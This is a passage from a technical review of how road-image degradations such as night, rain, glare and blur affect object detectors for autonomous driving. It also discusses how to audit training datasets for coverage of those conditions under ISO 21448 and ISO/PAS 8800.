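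Most of these tests apply one degradation at a time, but real degradations also occur together. In the dark, for example, a camera lengthens its exposure, so its images have both noise and motion blur. Software can easily combine degradations, but the order matters, and Becker and colleagues ask researchers to report it. In a camera, movement blurs the scene before the sensor adds noise, so the noise stays sharp. Software that adds the noise first and then blurs the image over 10 pixels reduces the noise to about a third of its strength. The result looks like a night photograph but lacks most of the noise that makes night difficult for a detector.

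## Tests on road images that were degraded when taken

Photographs taken at night, in rain or against the sun contain natural degradation, meaning degradation present when the camera took the image. Testing on them avoids the question of whether software imitates a degradation well. Researchers usually sort labelled road images by condition, run a detector on each group and compare the scores. The drawback is that the groups differ in much more than light or weather.

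### Scores at night and in bad weather

Mirza, Buerkle and colleagues (2021) made an early comparison of this kind in *Robustness of Object Detectors in Degrading Weather Conditions*. They trained YOLOv3, a 2018 detector, separately on each of three datasets recorded from cars. The table gives its mAP for cars and pedestrians at an overlap threshold of 0.5, with the number of test images in brackets.

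| Dataset | Day | Night | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 66.8 (12,648) | 41.7 (2,007) | 60.2 (4,517) |
| Waymo | 35.5 (7,500) | 21.9 (3,148) | 32.5, cars only (199) |
| A*3D | 68.9 (14,012) | 36.5 (4,964) | no images |

The night scores are 38% to 47% below the day scores. Rain lowered the nuScenes score by 10%. Waymo's rain score has to be compared with the daytime score for cars alone (42.1), which gives a loss of 23%, measured on only 199 images.

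For current detectors, the best breakdown by condition comes from Gohari, Mehr and Eskandarian (2026), in *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather*. They drove a car with five cameras on campus, highway, residential and rural routes in six conditions, and labelled 30 images for each combination. They then tested YOLOv8, which is fast enough to run in a car, Co-DETR, a large transformer, and SAM3, a general vision model that finds objects named in a text prompt. They discarded boxes with a confidence below 0.5 before calculating mAP, so their figures also reflect falling confidence, unlike most mAP scores. Averaged over the four routes, the scores are:

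| Condition | YOLOv8 | Co-DETR | SAM3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sunlight | 35.1 | 60.5 | 59.1 |
| Fog | 33.2 | 58.0 | 60.8 |
| Rain | 36.9 | 59.5 | 58.4 |
| Snow | 34.8 | 55.8 | 53.8 |
| Low light | 39.6 | 54.6 | 59.7 |
| No light | 25.5 | 30.9 | 45.0 |

All three detectors did worst with no light, and each detector's other five scores were within 7 points of one another. Their lowest scores were on the unlit highway, at 12.9, 25.6 and 26.8, compared with 36.1, 62.1 and 60.5 on the highway in low light. Gohari and colleagues attribute this to darkness combined with motion blur at high speed. That fits the trade-off between noise and exposure time, but the test cannot separate the effects of darkness and blur.

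Each set of 30 images contains about 127 labelled objects on average, divided among eight classes, so chance strongly affects any single score. On the campus route, where the researchers also labelled 30 images taken in good light, SAM3 scored 49.6 on those images, 51.7 with no light and 68.9 in fog. Since fog does not make cars easier to see, the foggy images were probably easier for some other reason, such as nearer or less crowded traffic.

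### How a score can fall when darkness has no effect

Suppose a detector finds 90% of large objects and 50% of small ones, both by day and at night. Large objects make up 70% of the day set but only 40% of the night set. Total recall is then

day: 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78

night: 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.66.

Recall falls by 12 points although darkness has no effect on the detector. The groups also differ in object size, and this difference produces the apparent effect of darkness, which statisticians call confounding. Such differences are likely on real roads because traffic at night is often thinner and faster, with longer gaps between vehicles.

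Scoring each object size separately and weighting both sets by the same mix of sizes corrects for this. With the day set's mix, night recall is 0.78, the same as day recall. If darkness also reduced recall for small objects to 0.4, night recall would be 0.60 before adjustment and 0.75 after, so only 3 points of the 18-point gap would come from darkness. The same adjustment works for distance, occlusion or class if the dataset records them.

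Comparing total scores can mislead when they cover different classes of object. *WorkIng* (2026), a dataset of highway work zones, leaves buses, motorcycles and pedestrians out of its night score because it has too few labelled examples of them at night. The paper warns that its day and night totals are therefore not directly comparable.

Mirza and colleagues also scored PointPillars, a detector that uses only lidar (a laser scanner that supplies its own light), on the same datasets, which helps to check for confounding. Its mAP rose slightly at night, from 55.4 to 57.9 on nuScenes, from 53.8 to 54.6 on Waymo and from 60.4 to 61.6 on A*3D. If the night scenes had mostly contained distant or hidden objects, PointPillars should have scored lower too, so scene content probably explains only a small part of YOLOv3's loss. The check is imperfect because lidar may work better without sunlight,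 as Mirza and colleagues suggest, and that advantage could hide the effect of harder scenes.

Another possible confounder is the training data. Only about 10% of the nuScenes training images were taken at night, so some of YOLOv3's errors may come from having too few night images in training. *Mitigating Illumination-Induced Domain Shift in Night-Time Pedestrian Detection for Intelligent Vehicles* (George, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) kept the test images the same and varied the training. On night images from the EuroCity Persons dataset, two detectors had miss rates of 20% and 19% when trained on day images, and 14% and 16% when trained on night images. The test images therefore contained enough information to find some of the pedestrians that the day-trained detectors missed.

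*DarkDriving* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) pairs day and night images of the same scenes. A self-driving car followed the same paths by day and at night on a closed test field, past the same parked cars. Software paired images whose camera positions differed by at most 5 cm, and people then removed pairs in which something had moved. This left 9,538 pairs, 3,632 of them for testing. A YOLOv11 detector trained on COCO had an average precision of 0.316 for cars on the night images. The paper gives no score for the matching day images, so the detector's day and night performance can't be compared.

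Indirect evidence comes from a copy of the detector trained further on the field's daytime images, which scored 0.166 at night and 0.550 after a restoration network had brightened the night images. The cars, their sizes and their distances were the same in both tests, so the low score must come from how the night images looked. But the restoration network was trained on other frames from the same drives, and it may have learned what those places look like by day. The camera car also drove at only about 9 miles per hour to avoid motion blur, so even a complete comparison would understate the difficulty of a dark highway.

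### Rain in BDD100K

BDD100K is a collection of 100,000 images from dashboard cameras in varied places, weather and light. Each image is labelled by weather and time of day (day, night, or dawn and dusk), so the collection is often used to test the effects of natural degradation. *Analysis of the Impact of Rain on Perception in Automated Vehicle Applications* (Brophy, Mullins and colleagues, 2025), by a team from the universities of Galway and Limerick and the car-camera maker Valeo, compares 2,903 rainy images from BDD100K with 27,365 dry ones. It uses only daytime images so that the effects of rain are not confused with those of darkness.

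In tests, seven detectors trained on COCO performed almost the same overall in rain as in dry weather. At an overlap limit of 0.5, Faster R-CNN's average precision went from 0.39 in dry weather to 0.38 in rain, and that of a medium-sized YOLOv8 went from 0.311 to 0.313. Averaged over stricter overlap limits, precision fell by 0.003 for objects smaller than 32 by 32 pixels, generally rose a little for medium-sized objects, and fell more for objects larger than 96 by 96 pixels, at worst from 0.512 to 0.448. Scoring sizes separately removes the confounding in the worked example, but the rainy and dry images still show different streets and traffic.

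Brophy and colleagues suggest that the gains may occur because, in rain, the background around an object loses detail while the object keeps most of its own, which may make the object easier to pick out. They call this explanation speculative. Contrast between objects and background fell slightly, which would make objects harder to pick out.

The labels are a more serious limitation, because BDD100K's "rainy" images include drizzle, downpours, drops on the windscreen and streets still wet after rain. If heavy rain cut a detector's score by a quarter but appeared in only a tenth of these images, the score across all rainy images would fall by about 2.5%, which is easy to miss. The study is good evidence that an ordinary rainy day does little harm to detection, but not that a downpour is safe. It also leaves out headlights reflected by wet roads at night.

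### LIVE-RoadImpairs and predicting failure from the image

*Assessing the Impact of Image Quality on Object-Detection Algorithms* (Venkataramanan, Facktor and colleagues, 2022) covers more kinds of degradation with far fewer images. Its LIVE-RoadImpairs dataset has 789 frames from road videos filmed on an iPhone 8. The researchers sorted the frames into groups by eye, and one frame can belong to several groups. The degradations are real, although the researchers produced one on purpose by spreading a thin layer of plant oil on the lens to imitate fingerprints.

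They labelled objects in 172 images for training and 50 for testing, and ran YOLOv3 on them. For each image they calculated an accuracy score between 0 and 1,

score = sum over objects of w × √(overlap × probability of the correct class),

where w is the object's share of the total area of all labelled boxes. If a lorry fills 95% of that area and scores 0.9, the image scores 0.86 even when the detector misses a motorcycle that fills the other 5%. The score therefore says little about small objects, and the labels include no pedestrians.

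| Condition | Images in dataset | Test images | True score | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No visible degradation | 172 | 7 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Out of focus | 91 | 6 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Night | 164 | 10 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Oncoming headlights | 65 | 3 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| Oil on the lens | 111 | 8 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Motion blur, weak | 68 | 2 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| Motion blur, strong | 45 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
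| Direct sunlight, weak | 25 | 3 | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Direct sunlight, strong | 13 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Rain, weak | 89 | 8 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Rain, strong | 19 | 3 | 0.06 | 0.56 |
| Snow, weak | 101 | 6 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Snow, strong | 1 | 0 | none | 0.28 |

The true scores appear to come only from the 50 test images, because strong snow is the only condition missing from that set and the only one without a true score. If so, the score for strong sunlight comes from one photograph and the score for strong rain from three. Weak motion blur scored higher than no degradation, but nearer cars in two images explain this better than any benefit from blur.

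The predicted scores come from a model that estimates how well YOLOv3 will do without running it. The model applies 12 filters, covering three scales and four directions, to a smaller copy of the image. The filters respond to edges and texture, much as a detector's early layers do. For each block of 50 by 50 pixels, the model computes 60 numbers that describe how the filter responses vary. It averages these numbers over the image, giving more weight to places where the training images often contained objects, so flare high in the sky has little effect. A support vector regressor then converts the averages into a predicted score.

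The mean error on the test images was 0.26, and 38% of the predictions were within 0.2 of the true score. These results are poor, because answering 0.5 every time would give a mean error of 0.25 if true scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1. The researchers also tuned a setting on the test images, so the error on new images would probably be larger.

Venkataramanan and colleagues consider it fairer to compare each prediction with the average true score for its condition, and by that measure the median difference was 18.8%. But this mainly tests whether the model recognises conditions such as night or defocus. Safe driving requires detecting when the detector is failing on the current image, and such failures also depend on how large, distant and unusual the objects are. In strong rain, the model overestimated the detector's performance, which is the more dangerous kind of error. Its predictions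 averaged 0.56 over the whole dataset, while the detector scored 0.06 on the test images.

### Difficult exposure and blur in AViX

Wang, Yao and Shi, in *Edge-Assisted Object Perception for Autonomous Vehicles under Challenging Exposure and Blur Conditions*, introduce AViX, a dataset that covers only blur and exposure problems. They collected 10,000 images from cameras on a test car during 2024 and kept 800 with moderate to severe blur or exposure problems that occurred naturally. They labelled only cars and trucks, and set aside 160 images for testing.

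Their detector, YOLO-EXB, extends YOLOv8's backbone with attention modules that relate distant parts of an image. After training on AViX, it reached an mAP of 38.7, compared with 37.0 for YOLOv8 and 38.4 for YOLO11. A 0.3-point lead over YOLO11 on 160 images is hardly evidence of a better design, and YOLO11 had higher recall (62.1% against 60.4%).

At a confidence threshold of 0.5, YOLO-EXB found 63% of the cars and 27% of the trucks. The mAP scores published for the same threshold are unreliable. YOLO-EXB's published average precision for cars is 80.3% at an overlap limit of 0.5, but it could not exceed the 63% recall if missed cars counted as zero. The software probably filled in the missing part of the precision curve.

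AViX can be used to rank detectors on difficult images, but not to measure how much blur or poor exposure lowers detection, because it has no clear images for comparison and no separate scores for the two conditions. Trucks, for example, may be hard to detect even in clear images, since the label covers everything from pickups to container lorries.

### Labelled glare is scarce

For *GLARE*, Gray, Moraes and colleagues (2022) needed about 40 hours of dashcam video from around Orlando to get 18 minutes with both sun glare and a traffic sign in view. They took 2,157 images from those 18 minutes but kept up to 30 frames of the same sign, so there are far fewer independent scenes than images.

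Detectors trained on traffic signs without glare averaged an mAP of 19.4 on these images. This low score does not isolate the effect of glare, because the training images came from an older dataset with other cameras and included greyscale pictures. The same designs reached 39.6 when trained on glare images, so the glare had not erased most of the signs. Gray and colleagues also labelled only one sign per image, so a correct detection of a second sign would count as a false positive.

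Other datasets lack either object labels or real glare. Esfahani and Wang gathered 200 real images from the web and outlined the glare in each, but drew no boxes around objects, so the set can test glare detection but not object detection. In *Lens Flare-Aware Detector in Autonomous Driving* (2024), Ma and Aelterman found no driving dataset with enough flare, so they added simulated flare to 10,000 real road images from BDD100K.

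In *Towards safer roads*, Tran-Le, Patel and colleagues (2025) present a dataset of simulated rain, haze, night and sun flare, which a reader could easily mistake for photographs of bad weather. They used software to alter about 50,000 ordinary driving images in 12 ways each, so results on this dataset are evidence about simulated degradation. They added the flares by blending pictures into the sky. The network that turned day into night tended to add bright spots resembling moons, which the team reduced by darkening the sky first.

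### Objects that annotators cannot see

Annotators can only label objects they can see in the image. Suppose ten pedestrians stand on a street. By day, annotators label all ten and the detector finds eight, so its recall is 0.8. At night, annotators can see only six, and the detector finds five of those. Its measured recall rises to 0.83, although it now finds only half of the pedestrians. If it also finds one the annotators missed, that detection counts as a false positive.

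Gohari and colleagues labelled only objects they could identify and left out any that were 20 by 20 pixels or smaller, so their scores for unlit roads, though low, may still be too high. Scores can be too low when a dataset is labelled with the help of other sensors. Ma and Aelterman avoided nuScenes because some of its labelled objects are not visible in the camera image. A camera detector loses points for missing these objects, and the lower score reflects the danger fairly but understates how much information the image provides.

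A second photograph of the same place in good conditions helps annotators label a degraded image. ACDC, a dataset published in 2021, gave its annotators this help by pairing images taken in fog, rain, snow and at night with normal images of roughly the same scene. The method works best for roads and buildings, since pedestrians and moving cars differ between the two visits. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) lists ACDC among the datasets with real adverse lighting, but ACDC was designed mainly for labelling every pixel rather than drawing boxes.

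### Where real and simulated tests disagree

The results for darkness from simulated and real images are consistent. In the simulations, darkening without noise did the least harm. The low-light images of Gohari and colleagues, which probably had enough light for a fairly clean picture, were about as easy as their images of rain or snow, while the unlit images were much harder. But none of the real-image studies separates noise from darkness and blur, so they don't directly confirm the simulated tests' finding that noise does the most damage.

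Lu found motion blur more harmful than Gaussian blur, but the order was reversed in LIVE-RoadImpairs, where out-of-focus images scored 0.39 and images with strong motion blur scored 0.67. Neither order should be generalised, because Lu's motion-blur streaks were extreme for daytime driving and the LIVE-RoadImpairs scores come from six out-of-focus images and four with strong motion blur.

The effect of rain ranged from almost harmless to severe, both with Ceccarelli and Secci's simulated drops and with the real rain in BDD100K and LIVE-RoadImpairs.

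Results from simulated and real images differ most clearly on glare. Simulated lens flare lowered the scores of Ceccarelli and Secci's single-camera detectors by about 30 points, but direct sunlight appears no worse than rain in the four-route averages. On the campus route, the only one with images in good light, direct sunlight lowered the scores of YOLOv8 and Co-DETR by 12 points each, while SAM3's score rose by 4. However, "direct sunlight" describes the weather, and the test car's five cameras faced in different directions, so the sun can have shone into only some of them at a time. Real flare also often covers only sky, unlike simulated flare placed at random. An average over sunny images is therefore a poor measure of how well a model performs when a low sun is directly behind a pedestrian.

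## Counting degraded conditions in a training set

A detector that misses pedestrians at night may have trained on too few night images, as the comparison by George and colleagues suggested. To check, a developer can label every training image by condition (night, motion blur, haze and so on) and count the images under each label. This measures coverage, the extent to which a dataset contains the conditions, or combinations of conditions, that a system will meet. The developer also needs a list of conditions and a rule for how many images are enough. Methods that compare image statistics can do without the labels.

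### From a list of conditions to a query

Vonderhaar, Elvira and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Training Datasets for Machine Learning with Ontologies*, carried out a complete audit of this kind for an emergency-vehicle detector. They began with ontologies, which are formal, computer-searchable lists of concepts and the relations between them. One covers types of emergency vehicle and another covers image quality. They found no existing ontology of image quality, so they took the categories and value ranges for theirs from research papers. The table gives these ranges and how many of the 504 training images they counted at each level.

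| Characteristic | Levels | Images at each level |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | none / 1–15 pixels / 15–30 pixels | 435 / 63 / 6 |
| Gaussian blur | none / 1–15 pixels / 15–30 pixels | 482 / 16 / 6 |
| Haze | none / 1–15 pixels / 15–30 pixels | 484 / 11 / 9 |
| Motion blur | none / 1–15 pixels / 15–30 pixels | 468 / 30 / 6 |
| Contrast (relative luminance) | 0–0.5 / 0.5–1 | 54 / 450 |
| Illumination | night, under 1,000 lux / dim day, up to 11,000 lux / bright day | 54 / 121 / 329 |
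| Occlusion | none / 1–40% / 40–60% / 60–80% | 307 / 107 / 42 / 48 |
| Resolution (pixels per side) | 32–64 / 64–256 / 256–512 | 1 / 3 / 499 |

In total, 20 images had haze (4%), 36 had motion blur (7%) and 54 showed night scenes (11%).

The researchers collected the pictures through Google Images. Most were clear, and they added most of the degradation with software, so they knew its strength. They recognised night scenes by eye. They then drew a box around each vehicle and, for each quality level, a box around the whole image.

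A program converted these labels into triples, which are statements with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "image 12, has part, tow truck" or "image 12, has part, low motion blur". The triples form a graph that links images to vehicles and conditions. A query in the search language SPARQL counts the images linked to a given condition. If the count is zero, or well below the number the developer intended, the training set has a gap.

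A spreadsheet could produce the same counts, but a graph is more useful when the labels form a hierarchy, because a search for fire vehicles can then include every type of fire engine. A graph also makes it easy to search for combinations, such as police cars at night with motion blur. Vonderhaar and colleagues recommend that every class of vehicle appear with every type of degradation, but they publish counts only for single conditions. Their 20 hazy images average about three for each of the six vehicle categories. If motion blur and night occurred independently, about four of the 504 images would have both (36 × 54 ÷ 504), but there would be none if the researchers blurred only daytime pictures.

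The audit revealed one unplanned imbalance. The researchers wanted 84 images of each vehicle category, but the queries found 103 with medical vehicles, 93 with fire vehicles and 92 with police vehicles, because some images show several vehicles.

### Gaps in the list itself

A query can find gaps only in the conditions on the list. Glare is not on this list, so a training set with no images of a low sun would pass the audit. Sensor noise is also missing, although it did the most damage in Lu's simulations. Strong glare lowers contrast, but so does haze, and a count of low-contrast images cannot separate the two.

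Some of the ranges are also hard to use. The effect of a blur measured in pixels depends on the size of the image. A 15-pixel streak crosses 3% of an image 512 pixels wide but less than 1% of one 1,600 pixels wide. The haze levels are also given in pixels, with limits taken from a paper on motion blur, but haze has no length in pixels. "Night" covers everything below 1,000 lux, so a lit street and an unlit motorway get the same label. The detectors that Gohari and colleagues tested did far worse on an unlit highway than on a highway in low light, so a useful audit needs at least two levels of night.

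### A test with 15 hazy images

To test whether such gaps matter, Vonderhaar and colleagues trained one YOLOv8 detector on the full set, one on a set without tow trucks and one on a set without haze. The first detector identified 15 of 16 tow trucks and the second identified none. The second detector's failure was almost certain in advance, because a detector cannot learn to label a class that is missing from its training data.

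The haze test is more informative because every vehicle class was present in both training sets. The detector trained with haze identified the vehicle in 10 of 15 hazy images, and the one trained without haze did so in 6. The detector trained without haze did much better in light haze than in dense haze, while the one trained with haze could handle both.

The difference is in the expected direction, but 15 images are too few to show that it is real. If training with haze made no difference and the 16 correct answers fell at random between the two detectors, the probability of a split at least as uneven as 10 and 6 would be about 0.27 by Fisher's exact test.

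This calculation treats the two sets of results as independent, but both detectors were tested on the same 15 images. A paired test uses only the images on which exactly one detector was right. In the most favourable case, the detector trained with haze was right on all six images that the other got right, plus four more, and the paired test gives a probability of 0.125. If the detectors agreed less often, the probability could be as high as 0.42. Even the lower figure is well above the conventional limit of 0.05. If the true success rates were 67% and 40%, an unpaired experiment would need about 60 hazy images per detector for an 80% chance of getting below that limit.

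The two detectors also differed in ways unrelated to haze. On the general test images, the detector trained without haze had lower recall than the other (0.46 versus 0.59) and higher precision (0.74 versus 0.41). It may therefore have missed vehicles in haze partly because it missed more vehicles in general. Its training set also had fewer low-contrast images (40 versus 54). The researchers trained only one detector on each set, so they could not measure how much the results would vary if they repeated the training.

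Since most of the degradation was simulated, the result may not apply to fog on a road.

Vonderhaar and colleagues suggest that the difference was small because the full training set had too few hazy images. That is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it because they did not try training with more hazy images.

### Counting pairs of conditions

Counting each condition separately can fail to reveal that a dangerous combination is missing. A training set might contain many night images and many blurred images, but no blurred night images. Requiring images of every combination quickly becomes impractical, because each new condition multiplies the number of combinations.

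Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018), in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, propose a compromise called projection coverage. The developer chooses a small number k and checks every combination of k conditions, ignoring the others. With k = 2, the audit counts pairs:

pair coverage = sum over all pairs of min(images with the pair, images required) ÷ sum over all pairs of images required.

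The minimum prevents a surplus of one pair from making up for a shortage of another. The formula leaves out impossible pairs, such as driving in the second lane of a one-lane road.

An audit might use three light levels, three blur levels and glare that is either present or absent. This gives 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 full combinations. There are 3 × 3 = 9 pairs of light and blur, 3 × 2 = 6 of light and glare, and 3 × 2 = 6 of blur and glare, for a total of 21 pairs. Nine suitably chosen images can cover all 21.

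| | No blur | Slight blur | Strong blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | no glare | no glare | glare |
| Dusk | glare | no glare | no glare |
| Night | no glare | glare | no glare |

Each cell is one image. Every row and every column contains both glare and no glare, so pair coverage is 100% if each pair requires only one image. But nine of the 18 full combinations are missing, including strong blur at night with glare, which a camera might record when it faces oncoming headlights in a bend on an unlit road. Adding a million more images of the nine combinations already present would leave the other nine missing, and pair coverage would still be 100%.

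With more conditions, pairs save far more work. For 20 conditions with three values each, there are about 3.5 billion full combinations but only 1,710 pairs. (Cheng and colleagues give 10,260 for combinations of three conditions, but 1,140 groups of three with 27 combinations each make 30,780.)

They also wrote a program that looks for the image that would cover the most uncovered pairs if added next. Their example has six conditions: weather, road curvature, number of lanes, current lane, whether there is a vehicle ahead, and whether there is an oncoming vehicle. Starting from five images, the program covered all 69 possible pairs by adding six more, which they generated with a driving simulator. The final 11 images can include at most 11 of the 72 possible combinations of all six conditions.

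Pair coverage works best if a detector's response to three conditions can be predicted from its responses to pairs. That is doubtful for cameras, because darkness, motion blur and glare can make one another worse. Pair coverage is therefore better used as a minimum, to which a developer adds by hand a short list of dangerous three-condition combinations.

### Covering the design domain and covering the driving data

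*Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of gap in a dataset. The collected examples may not cover the whole operational design domain, which is the range of road, weather and light conditions in which a driving system is meant to work. They may also leave out something relevant in the recorded driving data.

A training set labelled with Vonderhaar and colleagues' list could fail either test on glare. If the set contains no images with glare, it does not cover a design domain that includes low sun, and the remedy is to collect more images. If it contains 100 such images but the list has no label for glare, the audit does not record the glare, and it is enough to add a label and go through the existing images again.

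De Gelder and colleagues tried their measures on drone recordings of German motorways, which contain more than 100,000 vehicles. They sorted the traffic into ten kinds of scenario, such as another car cutting in, and marked each scenario with tags from a list of 18. None of the tags concerned light or weather. For the design domain, they calculated

coverage = average over all pairs of tag and scenario kind of min(examples found, n) ÷ n,

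where n is the number of examples required. With n = 10, coverage was 100%, and it fell as they raised n far enough.

About 75% of the recorded driving time belonged to at least one of the ten scenarios. In the other 25%, no nearby vehicle fitted any of the ten descriptions. Adding a category for driving with no vehicle ahead would have raised coverage to 100%, but so would adding "driving on a motorway", which is much less useful because it applies to all of the recorded driving. Full coverage therefore doesn't show that the categories are useful. The same is true in an audit of image quality, where the labels "clear" and "degraded" together cover every image.

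De Gelder and colleagues add that the design domain may differ from the conditions a car meets. A manufacturer can exclude dense fog from that domain, but fog can still form while the car is on the road.

### What the standards ask for

Two documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) apply to these questions. The first, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise without a fault because the system's specification or performance is inadequate. One example is a working camera that cannot detect a pedestrian against the sun. Under the standard, developers identify triggering conditions, which are circumstances that can turn such a weakness into hazardous behaviour. The standard includes separate guidance on conditions that affect sensors. Developers then judge whether the system's response is acceptable.

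ISO 21448 does not include a reliable method for finding these conditions. In a 2025 master's thesis at the Technical University of Munich, *Developing a Tool-Assisted Approach for Triggering Condition Analysis with ISO 21448 Compliance*, Wan states that no mature method exists and proposes one based on ontologies. The published edition of the standard is from 2022, and ISO had a revision at the working-draft stage in July 2026.

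The second document, ISO/PAS 8800, is ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). It extends ISO 21448 to systems that use AI and has a chapter on data. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, a guide for the British standards body BSI, lists what that chapter requires. Developers must:

- define a life cycle for each dataset, from collection to maintenance;
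- identify the properties of the data that matter for safety;
- analyse which shortcomings of the data could violate a safety requirement;
- write dataset requirements that prevent or reduce those shortcomings, and trace each one to a safety requirement.

Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025) explain in *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* that a complete dataset covers the system's defined inputs, including safety-critical scenarios and plausible disturbances of the image. Their example of an incomplete dataset is one without night images for a car meant to drive at night. To find such gaps, engineers can apply guide words such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to each requirement. For a requirement about pedestrians at night, applying "no" means asking what would happen if the data had none. (De Gelder and colleagues use "completeness" to mean that no values are missing.)

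Neither document sets a universal quota of night or glare images. ISO explains that AI has too many uses, and changes too quickly, for detailed requirements, so each project has to justify its own. A manufacturer therefore has to defend both its list of conditions and the number of images for each, and can't merely cite the standard.

### Who chooses the categories

A project's engineers choose the categories, and two teams can produce quite different lists. Hawkins gives an example for a traffic sign detector, drawing conditions from the design domain and from known weaknesses of such detectors. The table compares this list with that of Vonderhaar and colleagues.

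| Condition | Vonderhaar and colleagues | Hawkins |
|---|---|---|
| Blur from defocus or movement | yes | no |
| Glare | no | yes, by angle |
| Darkness | yes | yes |
| Fog or haze | yes | yes |
| Rain | no | yes |
| Sensor noise | no | no |

Each list omits something that is included as essential in the other, and both omit noise. In Hawkins's example, a step before the detector may remove noise or reject images that are too dark or noisy, which could justify leaving noise out. But rejecting images doesn't solve the problem, because the car must then stay safe without them.

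Categories can also come from the detector's behaviour. *Development of An Effective Corruption-Related Scenario-Based Testing Approach for Robustness Verification* (2023) groups simulated degradations by how similarly they affect a detector. In simulated city and motorway scenes, nine types formed three groups: fog with rain, six kinds of pixel fault, and raindrops on the windscreen. A stricter definition of similarity moved one pixel fault into a fourth group. Grouping them this way avoids counting the same difficulty twice under different names, but the groups depend on the detector and the scenes. For instance, raindrops and faulty pixel columns overlapped somewhat in the motorway scenes (0.38) but not at all in the city scenes.

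The same experiment suggests where to put the boundaries between levels. As visibility dropped from 200 m to 20 m, the detector's precision fell most steeply between 50 m and 20 m. A training set could contain hundreds of foggy images with 200 m visibility and none in that steepest range, and an audit with a single "fog" label would not reveal the gap.

People also have to apply the labels, or train software to do it. In *SCOUT*, Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues (2025) have people label a small set of driving scenes, then use those labels to fine-tune a vision-language model, which labels a larger set. A smaller network then learns to predict the model's labels from data the car's perception system has already computed. The labels describe traffic conflicts, such as a near-collision from behind. The approach may be less reliable for image quality, since the small network that Aher trained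 could barely recognise defocus or sensor noise. People therefore need to check an automatic audit separately for each condition it counts.

### How many images are enough

The answer can completely change how a dataset is judged. The four kinds of blur in the table by Vonderhaar and colleagues (counting haze as one) and the three levels of illumination make 15 levels in all. If we treat each level as a tag in the formula of de Gelder and colleagues, with no division into scenarios, the same 504 images score as follows.

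| Images required per level | Coverage |
|---|---|
| 5 | 100% |
| 50 | 65% |
| 100 | 53% |

De Gelder and colleagues leave the right threshold to future work. One of Abbaspour and colleagues' sample requirements is at least 10,000 labelled images for training and validation. In their test cases, 10,000 images pass and 9,999 fail, but they do not explain how they chose the number. A minimum total also does not limit how many of the images were taken in clear daylight.

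A dataset can be too small to cover every combination of conditions. The six conditions on Hawkins's full list, which also includes obscured and damaged signs, have three or four levels each and make 1,728 combinations. Hawkins's example requires every viable combination, and the conditions must appear for all classes of sign. With 43 classes, that comes to about 74,000 cases, including impossible ones, but the dataset has only about 52,000 images. The same six conditions make only 183 pairs of levels. The example uses synthetic images to make up for a shortage of images with heavy rain. This brings the count up to its target but doesn't show whether synthetic rain teaches a detector to cope with real rain.

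Statistics can provide a minimum number of examples for each condition in a test set. If a detector finds all of 300 independent pedestrians in some condition, its true miss rate there is below about 1% with 95% confidence, because a detector that missed 1% would find all 300 only one time in 20. Testing all 18 combinations in the earlier example to this standard would take 5,400 pedestrians.

No comparable formula gives the number of training images needed for a condition. A developer can train a model with 50, 100, 200 and 400 images of the condition and test each version on the same separate images. If recall is still rising at 400, the training set needs more. If recall has levelled off at a low value, more images of the same kind are unlikely to help, and the cause may be the camera.

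Both approaches depend on how many images are independent. Thirty frames of one sign, as in the glare dataset by Gray and colleagues, count as 30 images in a query but improve a detector little more than a few frames would. Abbaspour and colleagues also warn against splitting consecutive video frames between training and test sets, because the detector is then tested on images almost identical to those it was trained on. An audit should therefore count separate places and drives as well as images.

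### Exposure on the road or risk

Papers differ on the proportions a training set should have. Vonderhaar and colleagues argue that it should reflect how often each class and condition occurs in the real world. They did not know the real proportions of emergency vehicles, so they assumed equal ones. Hawkins asks for equal numbers of each traffic sign in the development data, however rare the sign is. Cheng and colleagues let experts weight each condition by importance, then multiply the weights of two conditions to get the number of images required with both. If night has a weight of 3 and strong blur a weight of 2, the set needs six images with both.

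A calculation shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a car meets 90% of pedestrians on clear days, when the first version of its detector misses 1% of them; 9% at night, when it misses 5%; and 1% against a low sun, when it misses 20%.

| Condition | Share of pedestrians | Miss rate | Share of all misses | Images out of 10,000, by exposure | Images out of 10,000, by misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
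| Clear day | 90% | 1% | 58% | 9,000 | 5,800 |
| Night | 9% | 5% | 29% | 900 | 2,900 |
| Low sun | 1% | 20% | 13% | 100 | 1,300 |

Low sun causes 13% of the misses, but it gets only 100 images if the dataset follows exposure, compared with 1,300 if it follows misses. A developer concerned with risk would also weight each miss by the likely harm, which raises the share of fast roads. One reason to follow risk rather than exposure in training is that a detector that already finds 99% of pedestrians on clear days has little to gain from another thousand clear images. The shares show where the detector fails, but they are only a starting point, because more images will not help if the sun has saturated the pixels that should show the pedestrian.

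A test set, unlike a training set, is used to measure performance, and its mix of conditions affects the result. In the example, the overall miss rate on the road is 1.55%, but a test set with equal numbers from the three conditions would give 8.7%, which overstates how often the car misses a pedestrian. Hawkins also treats verification data separately, saying that it should have a different balance from the development data and include extra images at the extremes and in difficult combinations, such as fog with a partly hidden sign in low light. A developer can include enough of these rare cases and still estimate the overall rate by weighting each condition's score by exposure.

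## Comparing image statistics with the training set

Developers can also check coverage without labels by calculating a few numbers from the pixels of each image and comparing them with the same numbers for the training set. Researchers call these no-reference statistics because they don't require a clear version of the same image, so they also work in a moving car, where no clear version exists.

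### Telling a dark image from a blurred one

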